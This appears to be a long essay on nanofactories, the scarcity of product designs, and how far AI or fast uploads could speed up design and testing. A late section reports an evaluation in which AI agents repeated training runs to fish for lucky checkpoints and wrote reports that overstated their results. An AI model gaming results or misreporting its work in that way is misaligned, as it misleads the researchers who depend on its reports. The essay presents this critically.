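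Dexterity is a different kind of limit, since building more robots doesn't help if they can't do the work. Human hands have thousands of touch sensors, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that current robots have nothing close to this. Binder replies that people who have lost their hands can farm and weld with two metal hooks on a cable, and that a factory can attach a tool directly to a robot's arm. People have also handled radioactive material with remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s, which suggests that robots have mostly lacked a good operator.

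Binder's examples are persuasive for much factory work, but less persuasive for repairs in cramped spaces or threading loose cables. Better hands would also worsen the shortage of parts. Tesla's current Optimus robot has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière estimate that similar designs could triple or more than triple the number of reducers per robot. Slow progress on dexterity could delay the start of growth by years. Its effect on the growth rate after that depends on how many jobs people still have to do and how quickly engineers can redesign equipment to eliminate those jobs.

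Davidson and Hadshar doubt that natural resources would stop growth, because shortages have never capped it before. However, past growth was much slower, which gave people decades to find substitutes. A more useful calculation by Binder finds that mining is only about 1 per cent of output and that poorer ores of the main metals would hardly slow growth. Some rarer metals might be harder to supply. One commenter calculated that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces, although manufacturers would use far less at that price.

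Oil is the clearest shortage, because building enough capital for a fourfold expansion would use up most of what remains. Coal would last much longer, but burning it would severely damage the climate. In Binder's model, an economy that ran day and night on solar or nuclear power would double in about a year and a half, before allowing for construction delays or consumption. The solar figure includes only four hours of battery storage, which Binder later agreed was not enough.

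Heat would eventually limit growth as well. The limit that Freitas proposed is a little over six doublings above the power people used in 1998. An economy that doubled every year, and used energy no more efficiently than now, would reach that limit within a decade.

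## Designs available on the day of the breakthrough

Researchers who study robot factories can mostly ignore design, because an industrial economy already has drawings for everything it makes. The first nanofactory would need instructions for placing molecules, and nobody has written those for a bicycle, a pump or a house. If each product takes months or years to design, the nanofactories could multiply for a few weeks but would then be of little use except to make more of the few products with working designs.

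Hanson had made a similar argument in a 1996 message to an online discussion list. Another member, Dan Clemmensen, expected rapid change because nanotechnology would help people make better nanotechnology. Hanson agreed about the feedback but pointed out that a feedback loop can run at any speed. People would still have to imagine, design, test, tune and market each product, and he expected this to be hard because the proposed machines were so complex. Clemmensen thought people might swap designs informally, as cooks trade recipes. Hanson thought good free designs might become common eventually, but not in the early years.

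### Designing before the machine exists

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler had suggested getting round the problem with design-ahead, which means using known science to design products that only future tools could build. Engineers can't usually do this in much detail, because they don't know how a future alloy or factory process will behave. Drexler thought molecular manufacturing was different because its parts are atoms, which already exist. Two carbon atoms of the same isotope are exactly alike, and scientists know a great deal about how they bond. An engineer could therefore specify a gear atom by atom and check it on a computer long before anyone could make it. Once a machine could build the gear, its owner would load the file and make it.

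Twenty years later, Drexler (2006) reported some progress in *Engines of Creation 2.0*. Computers had become 10,000 times more powerful, which allowed larger and more accurate models of molecules. Researchers could design and make a new protein in weeks, and a folded DNA structure of a million atoms in one working day. DNA suits this kind of design well because its bases pair by simple rules, so software can work out which strands should fold into a given shape.

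Standard parts don't always make design easy, as Yudkowsky's comparison with software shows. The difficulty depends on how well engineers can predict the behaviour of a very large number of parts together.

Designs were also still scarce when Phoenix surveyed them in 2003, 17 years after *Engines of Creation*. He looked at proposals for the factory itself, presumably the product that enthusiasts had studied most. One lacked control software and internal communications. Another didn't explain how feedstock would reach the machines. Drexler's 1992 proposal estimated the factory's mass and copying time but didn't describe the robots that would assemble its products. No one had finished designing the fabricator either.

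Part of the reason may be that nobody wanted to pay for designs. Drexler, who is not a neutral witness, says that molecular manufacturing became taboo in the United States for about a decade, and that the organisers of the government's nanotechnology programme took care not to spend anything on it. Private companies had little reason to fund the work either. Suppose a company spends $10 million on a design that it could sell for $100 million in 20 years, if nanofactories exist by then. At 5 per cent interest, the investment makes sense only if the chance that they will exist is above 26 per cent.

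If the breakthrough takes companies by surprise, most of a large library of designs won't exist yet, because companies will design ahead only if they expect the machine. A government might pay for a few weapon designs even if the machine seemed much less likely to be built, but those wouldn't give the machine's owners much to sell.

Early designs can also be for the wrong machine. In 1986 Drexler imagined microscopic "replicating assemblers" that would build products together. Further study convinced him that this was needlessly complicated and inefficient, and in *Nanosystems* (1992) he described desktop factories instead. An engineer who had spent those six years designing products for assemblers would have had to redo much of the work. Still, finding the mistake on paper took much less work than finding it after building the assemblers would have, which is a good reason to start early.

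### The two-week revolution

If design-ahead worked perfectly, a breakthrough could change the world very quickly. Ted Kaehler, a computer scientist, discussed this possibility in a chapter of *Nanotechnology* (MIT Press, 1996), edited by B. C. Crandall. In the "two-week revolution" scenario, the first assembler transforms the world in about two weeks because it can copy itself and the designs for what to build already exist.

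Critics of this idea object that engineers would have had no practice making molecular machines. People usually get better at making a new kind of product by making it, finding out what goes wrong and trying again, so designs prepared in advance would be full of bugs. The natural reply is that engineers can do some of this learning in simulation and the rest quickly, using a machine that can build a prototype in hours. Better instruments would help too. Kaehler's chapter pairs the two-week revolution with an "in-vivo nanoscope", a device for observing the molecular machinery inside living things.

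Two weeks is too short for production alone if it starts with a single fabricator, because Phoenix's design needs up to 40 days to go from one fabricator to a full-sized factory. If production starts with a finished factory, two weeks is enough for 22 doublings at 15 hours each, which would give about 4 million factories. If the factories also have to make their own solar collectors, and each doubling takes four days, there would be only about ten.

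Debugging imposes a separate limit. Suppose a prototype takes three hours to build, and engineers need a day to test it and correct one fault. They can correct about 12 faults in a fortnight, so a product with ten would be ready in that time, but one with 200 would take more than seven months. They could work on unrelated faults at the same time, but often they can't see the next fault until they have fixed the last. Making more copies wouldn't help much either. Engineers could test a million copies of a faulty pump to measure how often it fails, but they probably wouldn't learn much more about why it fails than they did from the first hundred.

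So a two-week revolution is conceivable for a very simple product that engineers have simulated well, but two weeks seems far too short for the whole economy, even if everything goes right with the factories.

### A supercomputer with no software

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes nanotechnology, offered a good comparison for the owner's position in a blog post replying to the futurist Michael Anissimov. Anissimov expected the number of nanofactories to grow nearly exponentially once the first model was good enough for people to adopt it widely.

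Much of the reply denies that the breakthrough would be sudden. It predicts that early nanofactories will be expensive, unreliable and limited to one type of material each. Skilled scientists might have to guide the machine through thousands of steps to make one new gadget. Owning one would be like owning ENIAC, an early electronic computer, in 1946, with decades of development still ahead.

The post then assumes the breakthrough has happened, and compares someone with an *advanced* nanofactory today to someone in 1946 with an IBM Blue Gene, a supercomputer from the 2000s, and no software. The computer's owner would have to enter every program in binary, using switches and lights on a panel. Even a simple screen for typing commands would take a lot of work to create.

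The owner of a computer without software mostly lacks the tools for making programs, such as programming languages and an operating system, rather than the finished programs. The owner of a nanofactory would similarly need software that turns a shape into a sequence of tool movements, a library of tested parts and a reliable simulator. These tools are also design knowledge, and engineers who had them could finish each later product much faster. The Foresight Institute expects fairly capable AI to help create these tools by the time nanofactories exist.

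But the owner of a Blue Gene in 1946 might not have had to wait decades to do something useful with it. The US Army paid for ENIAC to calculate artillery tables. A program for calculating a shell's path is short, since it repeats the same few steps of arithmetic for each moment of the flight. Somebody who understood the mathematics and the machine's instructions could have entered it by hand. The Blue Gene would then have done an enormous amount of valuable work, although word processors and video games would have come much later.

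Some products of a nanofactory would be like the artillery program. Drexler's 2006 list of what a 10-kilogram factory could make in a few hours includes hundreds of square metres of tough, flexible solar film, a stack of laptops with a billion processors each, and a trillion medical devices the size of cells. The film repeats one small pattern, so engineers would have to get only that pattern right. Drexler puts the film's raw material at about one cent per square metre. The laptop's processors could repeat a pattern too, but somebody would have to write software that can use a billion of them at once. The medical devices would also have to work safely inside a patient. A shortage of designs would therefore delay some products far more than others, and the first few products might be valuable enough to change a lot by themselves.

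### Faults that stay hidden

Yudkowsky's objection to *Nanosystems* is that real components may not fail as visibly and cleanly as Drexler assumes. If so, debugging would take longer. Engineers can't start looking for a fault until they notice it. If a part fails long after the mistake that caused it, they have to work backwards through everything that happened in between. If a fragment from one broken gear jams another, they may spend weeks redesigning the wrong gear.

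A small calculation shows how much this could matter. If a product has n different parts, and each has an independent chance q of containing a design error, the chance that the whole design works the first time is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If a design has 10,000 parts and an average of one part in 10,000 has an error, the chance that the design has no errors is 37 per cent. If one part in 1,000 has an error, the chance falls to about 1 in 22,000, and the engineers should expect ten errors. If each error is obvious at once and takes a day to fix, they finish in ten days. If each takes three weeks to find, they need seven months, and nearly all of that time is spent finding the errors.

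Spare parts, such as the extra fabricators in Phoenix's factory, protect against random damage but not against design errors. If the fabricator's design contains a mistake, every spare has the same mistake, and the factory would copy it into each new factory.

Phoenix's approach may make some faults harder to find. He notes that optical sensors and electromagnets don't work at the nanometre scale and other sensors may take up too much room, so he designs the factory to work predictably with very little feedback. That is sensible for a machine that repeats a few reliable operations, but engineers would have less information when a new product went wrong.

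The main purpose of *Nanosystems* was to argue that a nanofactory is possible. Drexler's assumption weakens that argument less than it weakens any estimate of how soon a nanofactory would make complicated products. Engineers can find hidden faults given enough time, but they can't promise to find them within a fortnight.

### Standard blocks

Phoenix is the most optimistic about design. He thinks engineers could already do the preliminary design of a nanofactory, apart from the fabricator, and of many of its products. He is optimistic mostly because his approach avoids chemistry wherever possible.

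Many of Drexler's parts have specially arranged surface atoms, so a chemist would have to work on each one. Phoenix mostly avoids mechanical features smaller than about a nanometre, which means an engineer only has to draw a shape and the factory fills it with ordinary diamond. He calls this "bulk diamond". Mechanical engineers could use much of what they know, because many familiar mechanisms, such as cams and planetary gears, should still work at this scale.

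The parts go into standard blocks 200 nanometres wide. A block can hold a processor comparable to the Intel 8086, a chip from the late 1970s, or a shaft that carries 0.4 watts. Product designers could choose blocks from a catalogue and arrange them, much as electronics engineers do with chips. A product can also leave the factory folded and unfold later, so it can be much larger than the factory.

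A cube 10.5 centimetres wide contains about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ of these blocks. Nobody could design them one at a time, so the design work depends on how many *different* blocks there are. In an invented example, a catalogue has 1,000 kinds, and each takes an engineer a week to design, so a hundred engineers could finish it in ten weeks. But some blocks may interfere with their neighbours, and 1,000 kinds can form about half a million pairs. At an hour per pair, testing them all would take 57 years on one test bench or three weeks on a thousand. A nanofactory could build the thousand benches, so here cheap production would speed up design.

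*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives similar advice about designing an assembler. Freitas and Merkle recommend separate modules that engineers can build in several ways, and warn against overly clever designs. They prefer solutions with many similar alternatives that would also work. If one fails, engineers may then need only a small change instead of a new design.

Standard blocks would make a product's hardware easier to design, but designing its behaviour may still be difficult. Phoenix mentions J. Storrs Hall's "utility fog", a mass of tiny robots that would link up to imitate solid objects. It would be fairly simple to manufacture because all the robots are the same, but nobody had worked out the control software, and Phoenix expected such large cooperative systems to be hard to direct. His optimism is much more convincing for a strong beam or a pump than for anything that has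 to coordinate billions of moving parts.

Until someone builds the fabricator that Phoenix assumes, designers can only guess how accurately it will place material. A catalogue of designs prepared before then might need many corrections.

### Babbage's unbuilt computer

In discussing how to develop the assembler, Freitas and Merkle answer some critics who think it is pointless to design a machine that nobody can build. Their argument is also relevant to designing the assembler's products in advance, although those designs serve a different purpose from the design of the assembler.

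Freitas and Merkle propose working backwards from the goal. Engineers design the machine they want, ask what tools could make it, then ask what could make those tools, until they reach something a laboratory can do today. Criticism of each proposal leads to a simpler one. In 1919 the rocket pioneer Robert Goddard described how to send a small payload to the Moon, and designs for crewed moon rockets followed in the 1930s and 1940s. Freitas and Merkle think such work gave politicians the confidence to start Apollo once they had the money and the will.

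Their other main example is the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had planned in detail by 1834 but that nobody built. Engineers had electrical relays by the 1830s, and in 1941 Konrad Zuse built a programmable computer from about 2,600 of them. Freitas and Merkle conclude that somebody could have built a relay computer in the 1850s. They think the computer might have arrived almost a century sooner if Babbage had explored more kinds of design and explained the benefits better.

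This seems a better argument for exploring many designs than for the value of any single one. Babbage's plans existed for more than a hundred years and apparently did little to speed up the development of computers. A committee of the British Association reviewed them in 1878 and advised against building the engine, partly because the plans were incomplete and nobody knew the cost. Early designs may help, but one can reasonably doubt that they usually do.

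Ada Lovelace's program for the Analytical Engine is also a small example of designing a product before its machine exists. Published in 1843 as a table of operations, it has one division the wrong way round. Anyone running the program would soon have noticed strange results, but there was no engine to run it on. The program is still impressive, because the method is sound and the mistake is easy to correct. A library of nanofactory designs might be in a similar condition on the first day, with most of the thinking done and many small errors left to find.

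### When factories stand idle

Hanson approaches the question as an economist in *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*. He starts with a mild assumption about the technology and adds a stronger one each time:

| Scenario | Added assumption | What it means for design |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic precision | Manufacturers can put some atoms where they want them | Some new products become possible |
| General plants | Flexible factories replace most specialised ones | Retooling costs less, so products vary more |
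| Local production | Small, highly automated plants in or near homes make most goods | Hobbyists can design products, and people can copy designs illegally |
| Over-capacity | Plants are so fast and cheap that they are usually idle | Design, marketing and regulation make up most of the cost |
| Self-reproduction | A plant can copy itself in much less than a year | The first owner's advantage depends partly on what designs are available |

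He considers the milder scenarios more likely. His model for over-capacity is the home computer, which is idle most of the time. People buy more computing power than they normally use because it is cheap and they occasionally want it. If nanofactories became equally cheap, the first copy of a product would be expensive and the rest would cost very little, as with software and music.

If a design costs F and each copy costs m to make, then the average cost of n copies is

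m + F/n

Suppose a hypothetical product costs $100 million to design and $10 per copy to manufacture. If people make 10,000 copies, each costs $10,010 on average, nearly all of it for design. With 10 million copies, the average is $20, half of it for design. With a billion, it is $10.10, of which design accounts for only 10 cents. Design therefore makes up a much larger share of the cost of specialised products than of products everybody wants. Free manufacturing would do little for a patient with a rare disease if somebody still had to pay to design the treatment.

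Sellers might respond by bundling their designs. Hanson imagines people spending most of their income on a few "lifestyle packages", which would let them make a large range of clothes, furniture, food and cars at their local plant. Sellers would have to cooperate closely and stop customers from sharing designs across packages.

A nanofactory might stand idle because good designs are scarce or because its owner has already made what they wanted. Home computers sit idle for the second kind of reason, since there is more software than anyone could use but their owners have already done what they wanted to do. To tell whether a shortage of designs is the cause, we would have to know whether the owner would use the machine again if another good design were available. In the first months they probably would, since people would want many things that nobody had yet designed. Decades later, the owner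 may already have enough goods.

A large share of the cost going to design doesn't always mean a long delay. A company might spend $100 million on a design by employing a thousand people for six months or fifty people for ten years. Hanson's over-capacity scenario describes what people would pay for after the economy had adjusted, but not how long the adjustment would take.

### Copying, adapting and inventing

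The number of designs available on the first day depends on what counts as a new design. Millions of drawings of ordinary products already exist, so the owners wouldn't have to start from nothing.

A spanner is close to the easiest case. A file of its shape already exists, and with Phoenix's method the factory could fill that shape with diamond. The result might still be a bad spanner, because solid diamond can crack when somebody drops it or pulls too hard, whereas steel bends a little. Engineers would probably need a tougher internal structure, but they already know what a spanner has to do and how to test one.

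Once written, software that replaces steel with a suitable structure could work on thousands of other simple drawings. It might therefore add more designs than years of work on individual products. It would help less with a washing machine, because a factory that works mainly in carbon and hydrogen would need substitutes for the copper wires, rubber seals and motor.

Engineers who adapt a product also have to deal with the effects of the improvement. Freitas, for example, expects a much lighter car. An ordinary car weighing 1,500 kilograms becomes 1.2 times as heavy when it carries 300 kilograms of passengers. A car weighing 150 kilograms becomes three times as heavy, so its suspension and brakes have to cope with a much greater proportional change in weight. With only a driver in the car, the sideways force of the same gust of wind would be about seven times as large relative to the total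 weight. Engineers could add ballast or change the car's shape, but they could no longer rely on the old car's test results.

An entirely new product lacks even an agreed description of what it should do. Drexler suggests using molecular machinery to remove 100 parts per million of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. He calculates that this would take several terawatts for ten years, from solar arrays covering a square about 200 kilometres on a side. At one cent per square metre, the raw material for the arrays would cost only $400 million. Drexler has shown that the energy requirement is manageable, but before a factory could make the system, somebody would have to design the collectors, the pipes and a safe way to store nearly 800 billion tonnes of captured gas.

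The owners would probably begin with simple copies, because those are closest to ready. The inventions that Phoenix expected to make the nanofactory valuable would mostly come later, after far more design work.

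## Whether more intelligence would supply the missing designs

Somebody would have to do that design work, and how quickly they did it might decide how much the nanofactory changed. People who think intelligence would be the last constraint reason roughly like this:

1. Factories that copy themselves make production plentiful.
2. The work that remains is designing products and putting them to use.
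3. Designing is mostly thinking.
4. So whoever can think faster or better sets the pace.

Yudkowsky's comparison with software is probably the best evidence for this view. Copying a program costs almost nothing, yet the world still needs millions of programmers. If nanofactories made physical goods as easy to copy, good engineers might become the scarce resource in manufacturing too.

Each step has a weakness, though. Production becomes plentiful only if the owners can also copy the power supply and any parts they used to buy. Thinking also depends on production, because AI systems and uploads run on manufactured computers. In the comments on his 2008 essay, Yudkowsky guessed that a cubic metre of nanocomputers and a megawatt of electricity could run enough uploads to outnumber a group of human researchers. Five of Phoenix's factories would use that much power, so a nanofactory's owner could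 easily supply it, but nobody else could get the computers.

Putting products to use also takes permits, installation and training, which a clever plan can shorten but can't replace.

The claim that designing is mostly thinking is the most doubtful. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked how much of their research time people spend thinking and how much waiting for simulations and experiments. The reader wondered whether very fast uploads would get results any sooner from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. The uploads might analyse the data sooner, but the accelerator would take just as long to collect it.

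Even if designing is mostly thinking, the conclusion depends on how much "mostly" means. Amdahl's law gives the effect of thinking 10,000 times faster when the rest of the work takes as long as before:

| Share of design time spent thinking | How much faster designs are finished |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 99 times |
| 99.99% | 5,000 times |

If thinking takes up 90 per cent of the working time, doing it 100 times faster speeds up the whole job 9.2 times. Another hundredfold increase raises that only to almost 10. An owner who already has the first speedup would gain far more by shortening the other tenth of the work than by finding a cleverer designer.

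### An hour that holds a year

Yudkowsky's upload scenario shows how extreme the effect could be if almost nothing except thinking took time. In it, nanofactories already exist, and several countries are trying to make uploads that can do research. One team succeeds a day before the others, whose uploads still suffer seizures and memory faults. The successful uploads run on nanocomputers at 10,000 times human speed, and they start by improving themselves.

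The amount of thinking is the speed multiplied by the time on the clock. A year has about 8,766 hours, so one hour at 10,000 times human speed holds 1.1 years of thought. Yudkowsky imagines the uploads becoming ten times faster after the first hour and ten times faster again after the second:

| Hour | Speed compared with a human | Thinking done in that hour | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,000 times | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |
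| Second | 100,000 times | 11 years | 12.5 years |
| Third | 1,000,000 times | 114 years | 127 years |

If the uploads stayed at the third speed for the rest of the day, the team would do about 2,500 years of thinking before its rivals had a working upload.

Yudkowsky also considers a smaller lead, in which one group finds a way to make its uploads think 50 per cent faster fifty minutes before anyone else does. Fifty minutes at 10,000 times human speed is nearly a year of work, so the group gains almost half a year of extra thought. Yudkowsky supposes that the uploads use the time to find two more improvements of the same size. Together, the three would make them about 3.4 times as fast as at the start.

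He doesn't expect any of this to happen, partly because he thinks someone would first use such powerful computers to build a dangerous AI. Improving uploads is also the most favourable subject for fast thinkers, because uploads are software and the thinkers can test each change without leaving the computer.

A pump would be very different because the uploads would have to wait for prototypes. If Phoenix's factory takes three hours to build one, an upload running at 10,000 times human speed would experience a 3.4-year wait. Even at Drexler's 1,000 seconds, the wait would feel like nearly four months. The uploads would presumably simulate everything they could and build thousands of variants in each batch. That would help a great deal, but they would no longer make a year of progress in every hour of real time.

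### Faster, more and better thinkers

An upload running at 10,000 times human speed does as much thinking in an hour as 10,000 ordinary engineers, but the upload and the engineers would be good at different work.

The fast upload has the advantage over ten thousand engineers when each step depends on the one before, as it often does in debugging. The engineers can't divide up a sequence of hidden faults, but the upload can at least work out each correction almost immediately.

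Extra engineers are more useful when the work divides into separate pieces. With Phoenix's standard blocks, for example, one engineer can design a gear block while another designs a motor.

Real projects contain both kinds of work, and a large mathematical one gives some idea of the mixture. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. A Chinese-led team built an AI system, FormaTheoria, to translate parts of the classification's enormous proof into code that a computer can check line by line. 韩 (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, a *China Science Daily* article, that one theorem required a network of 30,298 linked statements. The longest chain, in which each statement relied on an earlier one, had 458 levels.

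If every statement took equally long, unlimited workers could finish the network at most 66 times as fast as one worker, because they would still have to complete all 458 levels in order. In practice, running independent tasks at the same time made the work 4.2 times faster. The order of the steps would not have limited the gain from making every AI agent 66 times faster.

Better thinkers can avoid some of the work altogether. Drexler's change from free-moving assemblers to desktop factories probably saved more effort than any number of engineers could have saved by designing assemblers faster. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) describes a more famous example from physics. In 1983 Robert Laughlin explained a puzzling electrical effect by guessing the right mathematical form, and he later won a Nobel Prize for it. A direct calculation would have had to follow a vast number of interacting electrons,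 which is beyond any computer, and even a million physicists working on it would not have succeeded.

The most useful kind of intelligence depends on why the designs are missing. More engineers could adapt thousands of existing drawings, but a product with many hidden faults needs engineers who work fast. If nobody knows what kind of machine could safely repair a cell, a few people with better ideas may help more than extra or faster engineers.

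### Whether the factory or the designers arrive first

Whether intelligence is scarce at the time of the breakthrough depends on which is invented first, the nanofactory or capable AI. If the nanofactory comes first, its owners will have only human engineers and the designs those engineers have prepared, so the machines may stand idle for years. If capable AI comes first, it can produce many designs before there is a factory to build them.

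If AI designers finished 200 designs a month for five years before anyone had a nanofactory, 12,000 designs would be ready on the first day. Even if nine in ten did not work, 1,200 useful products would remain. One factory running eight three-hour batches a day would need 150 days to make one batch of each. Production would therefore limit output at first, but only for about a week if factories doubled every 15 hours and had enough power.

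Whether uploads or nanocomputers come first also affects how fast the designers think. Yudkowsky notes that if uploads came first, they might run at a hundredth of human speed. A fifty-minute lead would then give them 30 seconds of thought instead of nearly a year. If nanocomputers came first, the earliest working upload would already have extremely fast hardware to run on.

Drexler expected machines to take over much of engineering. In *Engines of Creation*, he separated technical AI, which would deal with the physical world, from social AI, which would deal with people. If technical AI worked a million times faster than human engineers, he thought, it could do several centuries of design work overnight. Only computers built by molecular manufacturing could reach that speed, so his estimate is about what might happen once both technologies exist, not which comes first.

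The Foresight Institute expected capable AI to come first, and also thought nanocomputers would be among the first products. In that case, even a nanofactory with few designs could soon increase the supply of intelligence. This would require AI software ready to run on the new computers, which nobody had in 1986.

Davidson and Hadshar also put intelligence first, because office and research work covers a narrower range of tasks than physical work, people have left far more records of how they do it, and software doesn't have to cope with friction or dropped objects. They add that AI improves faster than robot technology. They estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, while robot technology takes one to four years to become twice as efficient. After five years at these rates, a dollar would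 buy about 180 times as much AI thinking, but only 2.4 to 32 times as much robot work.

They place nanotechnology last, though they allow that AI might develop it sooner. In both cases, AI would come before the nanofactory. Events up to late 2026 support that order, since AI agents were doing advanced mathematics while the most careful mechanosynthesis experiments were placing 18 atoms. In the 1980s it was reasonable to worry that a laboratory would have a nanofactory and nobody to design for it. That now seems unlikely, unless AI turns out to be poor at this kind of design.

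### Where AI was strongest by late 2026

The most impressive results come from mathematics. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents to translate the whole classification of finite simple groups into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The original proof, written by about 100 mathematicians, fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. The agents produced 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. In early September 2026, a member of the FormaTheoria team said a complete check was still very far off, but Axiom announced one less than eight weeks later.

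Another group of agents had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of code in 11 days with limited human guidance, according to *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026). By comparison, 15 people had needed six years to translate one theorem that FormaTheoria later covered, along with others, in seven months.

These projects resemble the design of a very large machine in that thousands of parts have to fit together, and one error can make everything that depends on it useless. Axiom found 34 significant places where the published proof needed repair, as well as many small mistakes. Engineers would love to check a library of nanofactory designs in the same way, but they have no equivalent of Lean for a pump. Lean checks each proof step almost at once, so an agent can immediately try again if the step is invalid.

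Physics calculations are closer to what a nanofactory designer needs. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists. A leading expert could typically solve one in a day or less, but specialists in neighbouring fields would take much longer. The best agent, which used the model GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right at an average cost of about $2.30 each. Several of its correct answers had seemed wrong until the experts found mistakes in their own solutions. Without internet access, it solved 46.

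The problems required known methods, and a computer could check the answers. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" problems, and say that a physicist does this kind of calculation only after choosing a theory and finding a good question to ask about it. In their experience, agents are not good at changing direction when a problem proves too hard, and often suggest new problems that physicists find uninteresting. Sous also finds that agents lose track of earlier work during long projects.

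The one problem that no agent solved was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. Designing a product is similar, since the engineer starts with the behaviour they want and looks for something that will behave that way. But this is only one problem, and the solution involved a rather loose reading of the question, so it is weak evidence.

### Research with expensive tests

AI did less well when agents had to invent something and run experiments to see whether it worked. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether agents could match a recent invention by human researchers, a training method in which an AI model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The two models tested hadn't seen this invention. Epoch gave each of them a good existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours on specialised AI chips.

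GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, or 35 per cent if we generously ignore how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in their training data did better, but fell short of the original result. That suggests they had trouble both thinking of the idea and carrying it out.

The agents also repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the random differences between them. Fable 5 described some of these runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Both agents' reports made the results look better than they were, so researchers had to check everything. An engineer who tested a faulty pump until it passed once would leave the installer with the same problem.

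Other tests of open-ended research have had similar results. In two case studies, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* gave agents the main question of an unpublished paper, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

These studies measure what AI can do alone. When people choose the direction, AI may already speed up research a good deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the investigators estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They tentatively attributed about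 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI.

The estimate is uncertain, because different ways of analysing the benchmarks give from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But even the middle of that range would matter to a nanofactory's owners. If human engineers would need ten years to build a useful library of designs, doubling their pace would save five years, even if no AI could invent products by itself.

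Ordinary professional work falls between these extremes. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of Epoch's regular jobs, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best two models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. In a smaller attempt the previous February, AI had failed every task, and the researcher who ran it had expected success only by the end of the decade. Given this rate of progress, the failures of 2026 may not be permanent.

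### From checked answers to working products

The evidence on engineering design itself is thinner. In one good result, according to *An Apple Picking Model for AI R&D*, an AI system beat the best human versions of a short program by more than 15 per cent. The program controls how a graphics chip carries out a calculation used in predicting the shapes of proteins. The expert engineers who had set the task said the AI's strategy was similar to the best human one but better executed. In a related contest to train a small language model quickly, people had made some of the deeper advances, including a new method that cut training time by 21 per cent. Both kinds of design are unusually easy to test, because the designer can run the program and time it.

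OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* includes demonstrations in which the model works on a circuit board and a car transmission. These show that an AI can use engineering software, which would be useful to a nanofactory's owners. But someone would have to build the transmission and drive the car for a long time to find out whether the design was good.

Designing seems to be mostly thinking for some products but not for others, depending on how well a computer can predict what the product will do. Drexler's argument for design-ahead is relevant to small molecular parts. If simulations of these parts prove reliable, AI might design them almost as quickly as it now produces proofs. The physics results make this more plausible, since much of the work would be accurate calculation with known methods.

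Unlike Lean, a simulator can be wrong about the physical world. Agents that search for lucky training runs would probably also find designs that pass only because of a mistake in the simulator, and a faster designer would find more of them. A thousand simulated gears might turn smoothly while the hundredth real one sticks because of a stray molecule missing from the model. A medical robot is even harder to test in simulation, because nobody can yet simulate a whole patient well enough to know what the robot would do inside one.

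## How much must be learned by physical testing

Designers often need facts that they can't work out from existing knowledge, however clever they are. For example, nobody can calculate exactly how long a new glue will hold in seawater, so somebody has to leave a glued joint in the sea and wait. More intelligence or more factories wouldn't make the glue age faster.

The delay from physical testing affects fast thinkers the most. To an upload running at 10,000 times human speed, a one-day experiment would feel like 10,000 days, or about 27 years. It could do other work in the meantime, but if its next decision depended on the result, it would have to wait.

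### Thinkism and the returns to intelligence

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in late 2008 that the need for physical testing would stop AI from transforming the world overnight. *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium, quotes a story in which a superhuman AI works out how artificial proteins fold, orders some from laboratories and has a working nanodevice two days later. Kelly predicts that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appears. He thinks the story confuses intelligence with work, a mistake he calls "thinkism".

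He argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading every existing paper, because the papers don't contain enough data. Simulations help, but somebody has to check them against the real process, which runs no faster than before.

Kelly is right that thinking can't replace missing data, but he doesn't estimate how much is missing. Protein folding is a mixed case. The AI system AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins so well that its creators won a Nobel Prize, but it learned from structures that scientists had spent decades measuring.

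Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and used to work in biology, takes a middle position. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) asks how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and how soon. He lists five things that limit the benefit:

| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells grow at their own pace, and one experiment often has to wait for another |
| Need for data | Physicists have too little accelerator data to choose between their theories |
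| Intrinsic complexity | Even a very good AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead |
| Constraints from humans | Clinical trials have legal requirements, and people are slow to change their habits |
| Physical laws | A chip can hold only so many transistors |

Amodei expects intelligence to get round some of these limits over time, for instance by developing cell cultures to replace animal experiments. He predicts that millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner would achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. The same few people often make these discoveries, many of which could have been made sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise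 it could be used to edit genes. To Amodei, this suggests that talent is scarcer than laboratory time.

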